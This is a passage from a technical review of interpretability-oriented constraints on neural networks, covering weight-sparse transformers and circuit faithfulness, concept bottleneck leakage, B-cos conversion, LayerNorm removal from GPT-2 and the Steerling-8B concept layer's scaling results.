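Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *The Journey Matters*, found a simpler rule for language models with 20% to 80% zeros. The loss depends on the average number of nonzero weights during training. At 80% zeros, their schedule kept an average of 40% of the starting weights during training and 20% at the end. The finished model matched a dense one with twice as many nonzero weights, for the same number of useful operations. Their software still multiplied by the zeros, so the actual compute was up to five times the figure they counted.

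This rule can't hold at the sparsity that Gao and colleagues use. A model with 99% zeros would have an average density of 26%, so the rule predicts that it would perform like a dense model about a quarter of its size. Training it with dense kernels would then take about four times as much compute as training that dense model, not 100 to 1,000 times as much. Somewhere beyond 80% zeros, the missing connections must start to reduce performance much more.

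The range Gao and colleagues report fits better with the assumption that an extremely sparse model performs only as well as a dense model with the same number of nonzero weights. Dense kernels would then do 100 times the necessary work when one weight in a hundred is nonzero, and 1,000 times when one in a thousand is, which matches the reported range. Most of the inference compute would go to multiplying by zeros. This is only suggestive, because their models also have sparse activations and unusually small attention heads, and the scaling laws don't cover such high sparsity.

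Moderate sparsity can even save compute when data is scarce. In *When Data Is Scarce*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 93.75% of their weights set to zero, for up to 16 passes over the same text. Sparse models kept improving through more repetition than dense models did. With 1.3 billion unique tokens, their fitted law predicts that a model with 0.68 billion nonzero weights would need about an eighth of the training compute to match the best dense model, which has 2.6 billion weights.

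In those experiments, loss was lowest at about 45–50% sparsity, and a sparsity of about 60–70% matched the best dense model with the least compute. For a fixed number of nonzero weights, the loss usually stopped falling or rose slightly near the highest sparsity. With 60% zeros, a neuron in a model 2,048 numbers wide would still have about 800 inputs, far too many to follow by hand. Readable circuits therefore require much higher sparsity than saving compute does.

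### Whether the circuits are faithful

A small circuit is useful only if it shows how the original model works. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiments with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, although the advantage was weaker on one of the three tasks. The circuits also looked interpretable, but four further tests suggested that pruning can produce circuits that work differently from the original model.

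Pruning could produce a behaviour that made no sense. Drori changed a pronoun task so that the correct word was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after a sentence about a woman. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this task with over 95% accuracy. The ordinary pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes, so the nonsense task was harder, but arguably it should have had no small circuit.

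Pruning also removed an important attention pattern. The original model attended back to the person's name, while the pruned circuit attended equally to every word and relied on nodes that responded only to names. Some nodes changed function. For example, one distinguished questions from statements only in the pruned model.

The circuits also generalised differently. In prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the correct pronoun refers to the first person. Drori pruned one model 100 times using only prompts with one male and one female name. Of the 77 circuits that reached the target loss, many had apparently learned to choose the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. That rule gives the wrong pronoun when both people have the same gender, but the original model was right on 81% of such prompts.

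Normalisation may explain part of the problem. Pruning makes the activations smaller, and the final normalisation step scales them back up, so a few small contributions can determine the answer. Keeping the original scale made the circuits much larger, and improved generalisation in one model but worsened it in another.

Gao and colleagues do not appear to have published a formal reply, but they had already acknowledged in their paper that the circuits are not fully faithful. Causal scrubbing, a stricter test, replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other inputs instead of a fixed average. In early experiments, this test was much harder for their circuits to pass.

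An important difference between the studies is that Drori set deleted nodes to zero, because this usually gave smaller circuits than mean ablation. A commenter on the post wrote that "in our experiments we generally found the opposite". Drori accepts that mean ablation might have been more faithful, but it would have required about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* explains that the choice of ablation also matters for circuits in ordinary models.

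Another commenter proposed a tougher test, in which an adversary deletes whichever set of unneeded nodes raises the loss most. A circuit would pass only if it worked with or without those nodes.

Drori's criticism is about pruning and doesn't settle whether weight-sparse training is worthwhile. It doesn't change how much compute the training takes, but it makes the benefit less certain, because the 16-fold reduction in circuit size came from the same kind of pruning and nobody has shown that it would hold under a stricter test of faithfulness.

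### Interpreting one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight to zero, leave the rest of the model intact and find the words whose predictions change most. A language model then writes short rules describing when the weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". This method avoids circuit pruning.

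A rule is tested by restoring the removed weight only where the rule applies. This must recover at least 75% of the loss caused by removing the weight, while restoring it everywhere else must recover at most 25%. The rule also can't apply to more than half of the text, which excludes rules that are nearly always true.

They scored each rule on text that the language model had not seen when writing it. The stricter test used ten separate samples and counted only weights that reliably passed:

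| Model | Passed on one new sample | Reliably passed on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages count only nonzero weights. The ICML version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. These figures match the single-sample results. The stricter test lowers every figure but increases the ratio of sparse to dense.

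These tests are better evidence than circuit size that sparsity makes the original model easier to understand, because each test changes only one weight. But 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model have no reliable description. The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes, and most refer to only one or two neighbouring tokens. Changing the language model that writes the rules shifted the rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the four models stayed in the same order.

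Part of the gap may exist because each weight in a dense model has only a small effect. When removing a weight barely changes the loss, measurement noise can hide any pattern. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with large effects had reliable descriptions.

### Bridges to dense models

A developer could run a dense model in production and use a sparse model only to explain it. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests getting around the inefficiency of sparse models either by extracting circuits from dense models or by finding more efficient ways to train interpretable ones.

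Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds of model with bridges. Before each attention and MLP block, an encoder translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder translates them back. They train the bridges and the sparse model together, with three goals in addition to the usual prediction loss:

- Each translation should be close to the other model's actual activations.
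- If the dense model runs the early layers and the sparse model finishes, the output should match the dense model's.
- The output should also match if the sparse model runs the early layers and the dense model finishes.

A researcher can then change an understandable node in the sparse model and translate the change into the dense model. In a four-layer example, when the researchers changed the node that records the type of quotation mark, the dense model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single mark rose steeply. In another task, they changed a node that indicates whether a line should end in a colon, and the dense model responded in the expected direction but less strongly.

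These results show that the sparse model's features can influence the dense model, but not that both models use the same circuit. There is some evidence that the models are similar, since tokens that are hard for sparse models to predict also tend to be hard for dense ones. The correlation is similar to the one between two dense models trained from different random starts.

With bridges, users can keep running the dense model, so inference takes no extra computation. The developer still has to train a sparse model and do additional computation for the translated runs. Gao and colleagues say that interpreting a whole frontier model this way would be prohibitively expensive. They propose instead training the sparse model on a narrow range of important behaviour, such as deception or refusal.

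Dense models may also be more readable than the comparison with sparse ones implies. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of ordinary MLP neurons are as sparse as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. They traced the neuron circuits without training a second model. Each neuron may still have thousands of connections, so these circuits explain the computation in less detail than circuits made of individual weights.

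## Concept bottlenecks in classifiers and fine-tuned models

Researchers have to work out what each neuron in a sparse circuit represents, but the designer of a concept bottleneck model chooses the meanings in advance by listing concepts with human names, such as "black wings" or "bone spur". The model has to base its prediction on its scores for those concepts. Most of these models are classifiers, so researchers usually measure the performance drop in accuracy points instead of nats.

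### From input to concepts to label

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, described a simple way to build a bottleneck into an ordinary network. They resized one layer to have one neuron per concept and trained each neuron to predict its concept. The first part of the model, g, turns an image x into concept scores, and the second part, f, turns those scores into a label:

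prediction = f(g(x))

They trained the two parts in three ways:

- **Independent:** f learns from the true concept labels and g learns separately. In use, f receives g's imperfect predictions, which it never saw in training.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions.
- **Joint:** both parts learn together by minimising the label loss plus λ times the concept loss. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network.

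A user can also correct the model's concept scores. If a radiologist sees a bone spur that the model missed, they can change the bone spur score and the model will recompute its answer.

One of the two tasks was to identify 200 bird species from photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. The other was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays on a four-level scale, using ten clinical findings. The X-ray column gives the root-mean-square error, which is roughly the size of a typical mistake, measured in grades.

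| Model | Bird error | X-ray error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Standard network, no concept labels | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Multitask network, concept labels but no bottleneck | 16.2% | 0.425 |

Koh and colleagues concluded that concept bottlenecks were competitive with standard networks. On bird images, the joint bottleneck made about 14% more errors than the standard network, and the independent one made 37% more. On X-rays, all three bottlenecks did slightly better than the standard network.

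However, the standard network is not quite a matched baseline, because it was trained without the concept labels. The multitask network was trained with them, but its prediction didn't have to pass through the concepts. Compared with the multitask network, the joint bottleneck's deficit on birds grows from 2.4 points to 3.7, and its advantage on X-rays shrinks to 0.007, which is within the variation between runs.

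A bottleneck can help because it leaves less to learn. Koh and colleagues analysed a linear model with d inputs and k concepts, where the concepts have noise variance σ_C² and the label has noise variance σ_Y². With a lot of training data, the excess error, meaning the error due to having only finitely many examples, satisfies:

bottleneck's excess error / standard model's excess error ≤ [(k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²] / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

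The bound is 0.1 when there are 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and a tenth as much noise in the concepts as in the label. On X-rays, the sequential bottleneck matched the standard network using about a quarter of the data. But the bound assumes that the label depends on the input only through the listed concepts.

### When the concepts are not enough

Suppose that a classifier has to tell apart four equally common bird species using three concepts:

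| Species | Black wings | Black beak | Forked tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Species A and B differ in eye colour, which isn't on the list. Even if g predicts every concept perfectly, it gives f the same vector, (1, 1, 0), for both. A fixed f must then give both species the same answer, which is wrong for half of their photographs. A and B make up half of the data, so accuracy cannot exceed 75%. An unconstrained network that used eye colour could reach 100%.

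Adding eye colour to the list would close that 25-point gap, but a larger network or more photographs would not. For A and B, f does best by giving each a probability of one half, which results in a loss of 0.69 nats. Averaged over all four species, the unavoidable loss is 0.35 nats.

In general, this minimum rise in loss equals the information about the label that the image contains and the concepts omit, written I(Y; X | C), where Y is the label, X the image and C the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, calls a list of concepts complete when this quantity is close to zero, and argues that real lists are usually incomplete.

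Koh and colleagues' tasks were unusually favourable to concept bottlenecks. Radiologists use the ten findings to assign the arthritis grade. For the birds, the researchers used majority vote to give every photograph of a species the same concept labels, so any two species with different labels could in principle be separated.

Espinosa Zarlenga cut the list of bird concepts to 22. An independent bottleneck then identified only 47.6% of the birds correctly, though it still predicted the concepts well, with an average AUC of 0.94.

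### How information leaks past the labels

The limit of 75% applies only if g passes yes-or-no answers to f. Most bottlenecks pass continuous scores instead. Suppose g gives "black wings" a score of 0.99 for species A and 0.90 for species B. Both scores count as yes, so every concept prediction is still correct. But f can predict A for scores above 0.95 and B for scores below it, which raises accuracy to 100%.

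Leakage occurs when the score for a concept such as "black wings" carries information about the species that the concept label does not contain. Joint training encourages leakage because it rewards any extra information that lowers the loss on the species label. The user then sees a correct list of concepts that doesn't explain the prediction.

Leakage may account for some of the joint bottleneck's accuracy on birds. In that model, Koh and colleagues gave f unbounded concept scores. When they squashed the scores to between 0 and 1, the error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, but correcting the concepts became more effective. They suspected that squashing made training harder, so leakage may not explain the whole increase in error.

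Neither accuracy alone nor concept accuracy can reveal leakage. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced concept predictions on the same two tasks back to the pixels behind them. Espinosa Zarlenga summarises the result as showing that a model can predict a concept accurately without relying only on features specific to that concept.

Researchers have proposed more direct tests:

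- **Shuffled concepts.** *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains a model after randomly reassigning the concept labels among the images. The labels then contain no information about the image, so accuracy above chance indicates leakage.
- **Revealed concepts.** The same paper replaces all the predicted concepts with their true values. If accuracy falls, the model was relying on something other than the concepts.
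- **Information scores.** *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) calculates how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than the true concept does. A second score does the same for pairs of concepts.
- **Least relevant concepts first.** *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) ranks concepts by how weakly they correlate with the label, then compares the accuracy available from learned and true concepts as the list grows. The score averages the cases in which the learned concepts do better.

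The information scores are only estimates. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found that the stability of its measure depended on which classifier was used to calculate it, and tested the measure mainly on synthetic data.

A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports concept-to-label leakage of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck, 0.108 for a probabilistic version and 0.002 for a design called ECBM, each from one training run. ECBM scores near zero because it bypasses its concepts and predicts the label directly from the image.

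### Accuracy and leakage in later bottlenecks

Newer bottlenecks often take their concepts from other AI models instead of using hand-labelled ones. *AnyBottle* (2026) reports that its bottleneck was at least as accurate as the black-box network it learned from on six image datasets, with far fewer concepts than earlier designs of this kind. On one of the six, ISIC-7, the black box was itself weak. Matching a black box is good evidence of a small performance loss only if the predictions really depend on the concepts.

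In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, revealing the true concepts raised accuracy for three designs, including one that passes only yes-or-no concept values to its classifier. It sharply lowered accuracy for a label-free bottleneck, whose classifier uses class information in the continuous concept scores. The label-free model's ordinary accuracy therefore overstates what its named concepts can support.

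*Chat-CBM* (2025) describes a similar case, in which standard bottlenecks were highly accurate on one dataset but correcting their concepts did not help. The paper attributes this to severe leakage. Chat-CBM instead gives the concepts to a frozen language model, which chooses the label. It beat a strict yes-or-no bottleneck on that dataset, and correcting its concepts helped. On datasets without concept labels, it was less accurate than two earlier designs when those could use all the training data.

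Comparing published accuracies across these designs is risky. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that the designs use different image networks and concept lists, and that some give the classifier direct access to image features. Its own model classifies images from text captions alone, which blocks one route for leakage but loses some visual information. Several designs with stronger image networks are more accurate.

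### Side channels

A designer can deliberately add a side channel that carries information around the concepts, instead of letting it leak by accident. Koh and colleagues suggested this for incomplete concept lists, but warned that f might then also get information about a listed concept from the side channel, so correcting that concept's score would no longer cleanly change the prediction.

Espinosa Zarlenga tested a hybrid model with the 22 named bird concepts and 500 unlabelled activations. It predicted the named concepts about as well as the independent bottleneck did, and its 73.3% accuracy was nearly 26 points higher. With ordinary joint training, a large side channel of unlabelled activations made the model almost unresponsive to corrections of the named concepts. To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga added a second label loss, calculated after setting every named concept to its true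 value. This made training about 10% slower for one design.

With the extra loss, the hybrid responded well to corrections and used the named concepts much as the independent bottleneck did. For a typical species, the two models had 4.3 of their five largest weights in common, compared with 4.5 for two independent bottlenecks trained from different random starts. Without the extra loss, the overlap was only 2.0.

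Espinosa Zarlenga calls this kind of leakage benign and argues that a partial explanation from an accurate model is better than a strict bottleneck that severely reduces accuracy. That is reasonable for someone who mainly wants to correct the model. But the five largest weights don't show how much the other activations contribute together, and that contribution is evidently large if they raise accuracy by 26 points. Someone who has to verify that a decision used only permitted information would still need the strict bottleneck, despite its lower accuracy.

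### A bottleneck for insurance claims

Insurance is one such setting, since a company may have to show that it decided who was at fault on legally acceptable grounds. Kenny and Shah (2024), in *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability*, added a concept layer to BERT, a pretrained language model often used for classifying text. Their model reads a written account of a car accident and decides whether the insured driver is liable, not liable or partly liable:

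1. BERT turns each sentence into a vector.
2. For each of eight concepts, such as the other driver taking no defensive action, the model averages the vectors of labelled example sentences into a prototype.
3. The sentence closest to the prototype sets the concept's score.
4. The model multiplies the scores by weights to choose a label. An industry expert fixed the sign of each weight, so evidence against the insured driver can never count in that driver's favour.

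Kenny and Shah repeated the experiment on beer reviews, which are publicly available:

| Model | Insurance accuracy | Beer review accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 68.68% | 84.16% |
| Prototypes without concept labels | 63.29% | 80.07% |
| Prototypes with concept labels | 60.75% | 77.41% |

The average drop from the first row to the last is 7.34 points, which the paper calls a regulation performance trade-off. The middle row suggests that the named concepts caused only part of this drop. Reading sentences separately and comparing them with prototypes lowered the average by about 4.7 points, and adding the concept labels and the expert's signs lowered it by another 2.6.

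Another version let BERT read the whole account before dividing it into sentences. It reached 66.28% on the insurance task, 2.4 points below the original. But its strongest concept for a sentence matched the human label only 20% of the time, compared with 46% for the stricter version. Kenny and Shah suggest that the sentence vectors were entangled with the rest of the text. The size of the trade-off therefore depends on how accurately the concept scores must reflect the concepts they are named after.

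They also ran a pilot study with eight professional claims adjusters. Each adjuster judged eight accounts, half of them with help from the model, which showed its prediction and highlighted the most important sentence. The adjusters took an average of 110 seconds per account with help and 123 without, and their average confidence was 6.5 out of 7 with help and 6.4 without. They made one mistake in total, on an account where they had the model's help.

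The evidence that the model helped is weak. The study's statistically significant result compares the five adjusters who were faster with help against the three who were slower. Groups chosen this way would differ even if the help had no effect. Across all eight adjusters, the 13-second difference is smaller than the reported uncertainty in either average. The study also had no group using the original BERT, so it can't show whether the explanations made up for the lost accuracy.

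Kenny and Shah added their concepts after pretraining, whereas the language model Steerling-8B had a concept layer from the start of it.

### Converting models to B-cos

Other conversions leave out named concepts and change the network's arithmetic so that its predictions are easier to trace to the input. A B-cos layer replaces each ordinary weighted sum with:

output = (w · x) × |cos(x, w)|^(B−1)

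Here w is a neuron's weight vector, scaled to length 1, and cos(x, w) measures how closely the input x aligns with w. With B = 1, this is an ordinary weighted sum. With B = 2, an input at 60 degrees to the weights produces half as much output as it would with B = 1, while a perfectly aligned input produces the same output. Training therefore pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in the input.

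B-cos networks also have no bias terms, so for any one input the whole network is equivalent to a single matrix multiplication. The contributions of individual pixels or words therefore add up exactly to the output.

Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, converted twelve pretrained image classifiers by deleting the biases, setting B to 2 and training further. These are five of the results on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs:

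| Network | Original | B-cos from scratch | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 68.7% | 71.5% |
| ResNet-50, older training recipe | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-50, stronger recipe | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% |
| ViT-Ti, a small transformer | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| ViTc-L, a larger transformer | 77.9% | 77.8% | 77.1% |

The twelve converted networks averaged 0.1 points below the originals, and five of them did better. But the converted networks had extra training, so the originals aren't matched baselines. When Arya and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 with B kept at 1, its accuracy also rose, from 69.6% to 70.6%. The ResNet-50 with the stronger recipe lost 3.6 points when converted, making 19% more errors. Conversion may therefore appear to preserve accuracy partly because most of the originals had room to improve.

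Training a B-cos network from scratch took 90 passes over the data. Ten of the twelve conversions matched that network's accuracy after 10 to 66 passes, and the other two never did. Conversion was less successful for CLIP, a model that links images with text. Even the best conversion lowered CLIP's accuracy on natural images without task-specific training from 51.5% to 47.2%.

*B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to language models, using a gentler B of 1.5. BERT's accuracy fell by about 1 point on both news topics and hate speech, and from 94.06% to 89.85% on film reviews, a 71% increase in errors. The conversion took place during the fine-tuning that BERT needs for any new task, and reached its best validation result in about 3,700 steps, half as many as ordinary fine-tuning. It therefore added almost no training compute. Another 20 passes of B-cos pretraining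 reduced the accuracy loss on film reviews to 2.3 points but took about 31,000 more steps.

In return, the explanations identified the important words more reliably than the best existing methods, and five annotators found them easier to understand. But the models with these explanations also overestimated how many hate-speech examples containing the word "black" were hateful or offensive, a problem that overall accuracy doesn't show. The true share was 49%, while the ordinary model labelled 53% that way, the model with B = 1.5 labelled 57%, and the model with B = 2.5 labelled 74%.

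### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

LayerNorm also makes ordinary transformers harder to analyse, because it divides each vector by its standard deviation, so the effect of any one component depends on all the others. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed LayerNorm from GPT-2, a family of older OpenAI language models.

They replaced the standard deviation with a fixed number, which makes the step linear. Doing this everywhere at once ruined the model, so they changed one LayerNorm at a time and fine-tuned in between. An added penalty kept the size of the vectors steady. As a control, they fine-tuned the original models for the same number of steps with LayerNorm in place. The table gives losses in nats on OpenWebText, the text they used for fine-tuning:

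| Model | Original | Fine-tuned control | Without LayerNorm | Gap to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (124 million parameters) | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| XL (1.5 billion parameters) | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

Every model without LayerNorm has a lower loss than the original GPT-2 but a higher loss than the control, which is the fair comparison. Fine-tuning for longer did not close the gap with the control.

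The conversions used about 160 million to 410 million tokens, roughly 0.3% to 1% of the original training data. The lost performance represents a larger share of training, since the XL model's gap of 0.025 nats is equivalent to losing about 18% of its training compute. This estimate uses the Chinchilla fit, which is only a rough guide for GPT-2.

Average loss on familiar text also did not reveal a serious failure. On The Pile, a more varied collection, the XL model's average loss without LayerNorm was 130 nats, compared with 2.4 for the original. Three samples out of 10,000 caused nearly all of the increase. They contained characters or combinations that were absent from the fine-tuning text, and the model was extremely overconfident about what came next. With such samples filtered out, the gap between the model and the control was 0.017 nats.

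Removing LayerNorm improved one interpretability method but not another. The first, a common method, estimates how much each component directly contributes to the model's next-token prediction. In GPT-2 Small, these estimates were off by about 49% on average, but without LayerNorm they were exact. The second method, which estimates the effect of swapping activations between two inputs, did not improve.

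*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a smaller loss increase of 0.0087 nats after removing all 25 normalisation steps from a modified model at GPT-2 scale. That figure compares the converted model with its starting point rather than with a fine-tuned control, so it probably understates how much the constraint hurts performance. The conversion took about 1.3 billion tokens. The converted model's loss was 0.112 nats lower than that of a model trained from scratch with a substitute for LayerNorm, so adding the constraint late hurt performance much less.

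Removing normalisation can also reduce the compute needed to run the model. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) reports up to 18% more tokens per second, with small increases in loss. The fastest versions kept the final normalisation step, which keeps the output's scale steady and is the hardest to remove.

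## Language models pretrained with a concept layer

Guide Labs, a San Francisco start-up, trained language models with a concept layer from the first step, whereas LayerNorm is removed from finished models that have already developed their own way of storing information. The company's largest model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters. Madsen and colleagues at the company conclude that the layer introduces "a small, fixed scaling offset" and that models become easier to understand as they grow.

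Guide Labs has a commercial interest in that conclusion. It serves Steerling-8B to users through a product called Clarity. Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?*, an outside developer's account of running the model, reports that the company has raised $9 million in seed funding. Guide Labs has released the model without its training code, so outsiders can test the finished model but can't easily repeat the scaling experiments.

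### How the layer splits a prediction

In an ordinary transformer, the last vector, h, goes straight to the output layer, which gives every possible next token a score called a logit. The concept layer sits between the two and writes h as a sum of three parts:

h = known part + unknown part + residual

- The known part is a weighted sum of 33,732 vectors, one for each concept in a library that the company built before training. The concepts range from broad topics to tones of voice.
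- The unknown part is a weighted sum of another 101,196 vectors, whose meanings nobody chose in advance.
- The residual is whatever remains after subtracting the other two parts from h.

A small network computes a weight between 0 and 1 for each concept. The final version of Steerling-8B uses only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones for each token.

A token's logit is the dot product of h with that token's weight vector, w. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the logit splits exactly into one contribution per part. For example, with w = (2, −1):

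| Part | Vector | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Known | (1, 0) | 2 |
| Unknown | (1.5, 0.5) | 2.5 |
| Residual | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Total (h) | (3, 1) | 5 |

The known and unknown parts split further into one contribution per concept.

The split would be exact for any choice of concepts, even random ones, because the residual makes up the difference, so the output layer of the finished model receives the same h as it would without the concept layer. Information that a strict concept bottleneck would block passes through the unknown part and the residual, which work like the side channels in classifiers. The layer can therefore affect performance only through the computation it uses and the way it changes training.

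### How training enforces the split

Training minimises the usual prediction loss plus three others:

- The concept loss compares the model's concept weights with labels for each chunk, a passage of roughly 150 to 256 tokens. A label says only that a concept occurs somewhere in the chunk, so the model combines its weights for all the tokens into one probability, 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)… Weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 give 0.6.
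- The reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to match what is left of h after subtracting the vectors of the concepts in the label.
- The independence loss penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts.

The last two update only the network that computes the unknown part, so they don't directly train the transformer. Training also randomly drops some of the residual, at a rate of 10% in pretraining and 30% later, so that the model can't rely on it too heavily. The predicted known part is often replaced with one built from the true labels, which discourages leakage.

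Madsen and colleagues trained a stricter version, without the residual, using a 1.5-billion-parameter backbone. Its loss stayed well above that of the same model with the residual, and its accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 0.25, levelled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36. They therefore kept the residual, and their scaling results describe the less strict design that includes it.

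Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that deleting the residual from the finished 8B model has "only a small effect" on several benchmarks. The two results are compatible, because the 8B model was trained with a residual, and a model may need it more during training than afterwards.

### The scaling experiment

The study covers autoregressive and diffusion models, each with and without the layer. Autoregressive models predict the next token from the preceding text, as most language models do. Diffusion models learn to fill in masked tokens. Guide Labs' version works on blocks of 64 tokens, and the prediction for each token can use its whole block and all earlier blocks.

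A diffusion model's loss is an estimate of an upper bound, so it isn't comparable with an autoregressive model's loss. It also depends on the estimation method. Four methods applied to the same diffusion models gave fitted loss floors between about 1.9 and 3.4 nats. The useful comparisons are therefore between models of the same kind, with and without the concept layer.

For each of the four families, Madsen and colleagues ran an isoFLOP comparison with four compute budgets and four to six model sizes at each:

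| Family | Budgets (operations) |
|---|---|
| Without the layer | 6 × 10^18, 10^19, 3 × 10^19, 10^20 |
| With the layer | 10^19, 3 × 10^19, 1.1 × 10^20, 3.1 × 10^20 |

The compute budgets span a factor of about 50, although the study describes the sweep as covering three orders of magnitude. The largest budget is about a tenth of the largest in the Chinchilla paper's isoFLOP experiments. The researchers trained all the models on the same data and with the same peak learning rate, which they did not tune for each size.

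They gave the constrained models higher budgets because the layer is larger than the transformer itself in the smallest models. The layer grows in proportion to the width of h, while the transformer grows with the square of the width and with the number of layers. The study gives the parameter counts behind the first column below, and its compute formula implies the second:

| Transformer size | Layer's share of parameters | Layer's share of training operations |
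|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 89% | 66% |
| 200 million | 38% | 24% |
| 1.5 billion | 12% | 9% |
| 5 billion | 5% | 4% |
| 8 billion | 4% | 3% |

The researchers then fitted two kinds of curve. The first is a power law without a floor, in which the lowest loss at each budget is proportional to compute raised to an exponent. The second includes a floor. The table gives 90% intervals in brackets:

| Family | Exponent | Floor, in nats |
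|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.857 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive with layer | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.193 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.658 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with layer | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.942 (0.14 to 2.47) |

The best model size also grew faster with compute when autoregressive models had the layer, with an exponent of 0.621 instead of 0.528. For the diffusion models, the exponent was 0.632 without the layer. An appendix gives the value with the layer as 0.686 in the text but 0.503 in a table, so it isn't clear whether the layer raised or lowered the exponent.

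### Whether the offset is small and fixed

The study's "fixed offset" is a shift in these exponents, so the loss curves don't stay a fixed distance apart. The exponents imply that each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss about 2.3% further with the concept layer than without it for autoregressive models, and 4.3% further for diffusion models. At a loss of 3 nats, that is about 0.07 and 0.13 nats. If the trend continued, the constrained models would eventually do better than the unconstrained ones.

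In an earlier study by the company, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) trained three sizes of each kind of model with and without the layer, on the same data. Their fitted lines were almost parallel, which they summarised as "a modest constant penalty in loss or error at fixed FLOPs". The newer fitted lines are not parallel, since the intervals for their exponents don't overlap within either pair. The earlier study also described a layer without a residual, the design that later did badly at 1.5 billion parameters.

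Madsen and colleagues attribute the steeper slope to the fixed concept library, which is oversized for the smallest models. They do not argue that the layer makes large models better. Their explanation is plausible, but the compute spent on the layer probably accounts for only part of the difference in slopes. With a 200-million-parameter transformer, the layer takes 24% of the operations. Losing that much compute raises the loss by less than 2% on the ordinary autoregressive curve, while the difference in slopes amounts to about 3.4% over the constrained models' range of budgets. The constraint itself may therefore be harder on small models, which have to fit the same 33,732 concepts into a much shorter vector.

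The mismatch in budgets doesn't explain the steeper slope either. A loss curve flattens as it approaches its floor, so testing the constrained models at higher budgets should have made their slope shallower.

If the library explains the trend, the gap should shrink as models grow and then settle at whatever gap the constraint itself causes in a large model. The experiment doesn't go to a large enough scale to show where that is. Both sets include the budgets 10^19 and 3 × 10^19, so they could be compared directly there without extrapolation. The study plots those losses but doesn't give the gap in nats or in compute.

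The fitted floors are even less informative about large models, although taken literally they favour the layer. Steerling-8B, a diffusion model with the layer, already has a loss of 2.72 nats. If the fitted floor of 2.658 nats for ordinary diffusion models were correct, no ordinary diffusion model could beat Steerling-8B by more than about 0.06 nats, however much compute it used. The fitted floor is probably wrong.

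### The 8B model and its missing twin

Madsen and colleagues also used the small diffusion models with the concept layer to predict the loss of Steerling-8B, whose training took 7.6 × 10^22 operations, about 250 times the largest budget in the fit. The curve with a floor predicted a loss of 2.61 nats, 0.11 below the actual 2.72. The power law without a floor predicted about 2.25.

The miss of 0.11 nats is large relative to the predicted reducible loss of 0.67 nats. If 1/a is about 6.5, as in the Chinchilla fit, the model reached the loss predicted for roughly 40% of its compute. Some of the shortfall may come from differences in training, since Steerling-8B used a broader mix of text than the small models and a masking schedule that its developers later judged too aggressive.

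The prediction tests whether constrained models follow their own curve, not how they compare with unconstrained ones. The study doesn't report the matched baseline needed to measure the layer's effect at this size, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model trained on the same data without the layer.

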